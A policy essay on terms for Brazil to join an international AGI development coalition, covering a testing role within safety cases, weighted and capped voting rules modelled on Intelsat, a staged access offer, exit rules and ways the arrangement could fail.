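A testing centre with half the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute would cost about 50 million dollars a year. The centre could have some influence without votes if the project had to use its results. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how this might work in a project run by the US government. Before moving to the next stage, developers would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model is safe enough. A board of technical experts could refuse permission, and staff would have a protected way to pursue a disagreement until somebody resolved it.

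The coalition could make Brazilian tests part of that safety case. The board would have to answer a warning in writing before deployment, and the testers could use the same channel for disagreements. The testers would learn about dangerous capabilities, so they should work on computers in a founder's country until Brazil had shown it could protect the results. Brazil could also help decide how to distribute subsidized access to the models in its region, for example to hospitals and schools, but its neighbours might suspect it of favouring Brazilians.

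Good standing with a chip quota and a testing role would be the best opening offer. It would give Brazil most of the practical benefits it wants without exposing the weights or requiring Brazil to find $10 billion. It would not meet Brazil's demand for a say in decisions, so the founders would also have to offer a credible way to gain one.

### Rules that would give Brazil more influence

Brazil's votes need not be proportional to the money it invests. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that a company develop AGI and sell several classes of shares. In its example, all shares earn the same profit, but some carry one vote each and others ten or a thousand. If the coalition sold Brazil shares with ten votes each, Brazil could buy as many votes for $1 billion as it would get from $10 billion of one-vote shares. Other members would lose some of their influence.

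#### A regional seat

Intelsat, MacAskill's model, offers a useful precedent. Its permanent agreement let five or more members from one region share a board seat regardless of how much they had invested, according to *Article IX*, the clause as published online by Japan's space agency, JAXA. The agreement allowed up to two such seats per region and five in all. Brazil ratified it in December 1972, as the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records.

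The 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean would together receive about 1.3 per cent of the AGI project's equity for free. This would pass the 1 per cent threshold for a seat if the treaty let them pool their equity and counted it as investment. A smaller group would need an exemption like Intelsat's. The states would find it harder to agree on a representative. At the International Monetary Fund, where groups of countries elect a director to cast their votes, Brazil, Argentina and Mexico belong to three different groups. Brazil's rivals would more easily accept a representative chosen by rotation, but Brazil would then have the seat only some of the time.

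#### A cap on American votes

During its interim period, Intelsat gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that the US share would never fall below 50.5 per cent, according to Forethought's history of the organization. The permanent agreement capped any member's share of the votes at 40 per cent and divided the excess equally among the other governors.

The same rule would change the AGI project more than a regional seat would. Suppose the board had 16 governors: the United States, the eight other founders, and seven non-founders who held all the remaining votes. The United States would fall from 52 to 40 per cent, and each of the other 15 governors would gain 0.8 points. The founders would then hold 61.4 per cent (40 for the United States and 21.4 for the other eight, up from 15), so they would need outside support for every major decision. Brazil's vote would rise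 from 1 to 1.8 per cent. Washington would probably refuse such a cap at first, but it accepted one in Intelsat's permanent agreement. It had promised to negotiate that agreement in return for favourable terms at the start.

#### A double majority

The treaty could require certain decisions to pass two tests. For example, the Council of the European Union normally needs the support of 55 per cent of its members, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. A population test would not help Brazil much. In a coalition made up of the nine founders, Brazil, and the six Latin American states that have signed Pax Silica or probably have, the founders would have about 72 per cent of the population and could pass the test alone. If India joined, it would have more people than all the other members combined and could block any decision subject to the test. Requiring a majority of the non-founding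 members would be a better second test, because Brazil could build a bloc among them.

Such rules can keep powerful states away. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that the United States wanted weighted voting in the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, and stayed out when it did not get this. The Authority's council instead requires a majority in each of several groups of states. The overview also cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organizations, in which those with consensus rules tended to get lower ratings for solving problems. The overview is a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models.

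#### A veto over deployment in Brazil

The founders could give Brazil the right to block the use of a particular model on its territory. They would lose little, because Brazilian courts could already order internet providers to block it. The veto would not let Brazil influence how the project trained AI, and Brazilians would still feel the effects of a model that other countries used in trade, finance or war.

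| Rule | Cost in speed | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| Regional seat | Small: the group must agree on instructions | Board papers may reach many governments |
| 40% cap on any member's votes | Moderate: founders must find allies for major decisions | Small, unless they trade access to secrets for votes |
| Majority of non-founders | Large: a second negotiation on each decision | Hostile states have more governments to pressure |
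| Veto over deployment in Brazil | None elsewhere; delays in Brazil | Almost none |

None of these rules should apply to an emergency pause, since a dangerous model might do harm while governments negotiated. Brazil could reasonably ask for the second majority only on decisions to lower the training threshold or to rule that a country had lost its good standing. To prevent indefinite delay, the treaty could borrow another Intelsat rule. During Intelsat's interim period, major decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for budgets, contracts, launches and the choice of satellites.

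### An order for the offer

The founders could give Brazil access in stages. Brazil's Congress should approve all the stages in one treaty, because a separate vote on each could take years. Brazil joined the AIIB more than five years after signing the bank's agreement.

| Stage | What Brazil does | What Brazil receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Good standing | Accepts the training limit and lets inspectors count its AI chips | A share of profits, paid access to models, a quota of frontier chips |
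| 2. Testing | Tests models in Portuguese and keeps sensitive results confidential | Supervised access before release; written answers to its findings |
| 3. Separation | Moves coalition work to staff and networks with no connection to Chinese equipment, and passes an outside audit | Some confidential research and a larger quota of chips |
| 4. Payment | Pays its first instalment | Votes in proportion to what it has paid; a place in a regional seat |
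| 5. Hosting | Completes several years without a serious breach | Sealed hardware that runs models without revealing the weights |

Testing comes before any confidential research so that the founders could learn, while a leak would do limited damage, whether Brazil could keep a secret. The third stage needs a fixed deadline.

For the fourth stage, the coalition could copy how the New Development Bank raises capital. Brazil would subscribe 10 billion dollars, paying 2 billion in cash over eight years and guaranteeing the rest. The cash payments would come to 250 million dollars a year, less than the instalment Brazil missed at the bank. The project could borrow against the guarantee to buy chips, but if the project failed, Brazilian taxpayers might have to pay the other 8 billion. Because votes would depend on cash paid, the treaty would need to give Brazil its seat before it had paid in full,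 perhaps through the regional group.

The treaty's clauses on court orders should apply from the first stage, so that Brazil would remain in good standing if a lawful order restricted a model's use there.

Exit rules would have to be stricter than Intelsat's, which let Taiwan's government leave within three months of giving notice in September 1976. A country that left an AGI project would take knowledge it could not return, so Brazil should have to give a year's notice and lose access to confidential research the day it gave notice. Its duty of secrecy would continue after it left. The project would buy back its equity at an agreed price, and inspectors would continue to count the chips it had bought. If Brazil kept to the training limit, it would return to good standing and keep its trade in AI. The same terms should apply if the other members expelled it. Otherwise, they could threaten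 to confiscate its investment whenever it disagreed with them.

### How the arrangement could fail

| Failure | Early sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A seat without influence | Founders settle decisions before the board meets, and drafts do not change after Brazil comments | Publish the reasons for rejecting its proposals; review the voting rules on a fixed date |
| Non-payment | The government's budget bill leaves out the next instalment | Reduce Brazil's votes in proportion, and restore them when it pays |
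| A leak | An audit finds shared accounts, or staff who also work with Chinese suppliers; somebody copies an unusual amount of data | Close that stage of access, replace passwords and keys, and investigate jointly |
| Withdrawal | Brazil leaves its board post empty, delays inspectors' visas, or has a leading presidential candidate who promises to leave | Talk to the opposition early; stop new deliveries of chips if notice comes |

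Non-payment would be the easiest failure to foresee. The Brazilian government must send its budget to Congress by the end of August, so the founders would know months in advance if it did not plan to pay. A leak might leave no sign, so the stages limit what could leak from Brazil.

Brazil might keep attending and paying for years without gaining any influence. Voting records would not reveal the problem if the board usually agreed, as Intelsat's members did in its early years. A better test would be to count how many of Brazil's proposals the board adopted against the initial wishes of the United States. If there were none after two or three years, critics in Brazil would have good evidence that the country was paying for membership without having a say in decisions, and withdrawal would become more likely.
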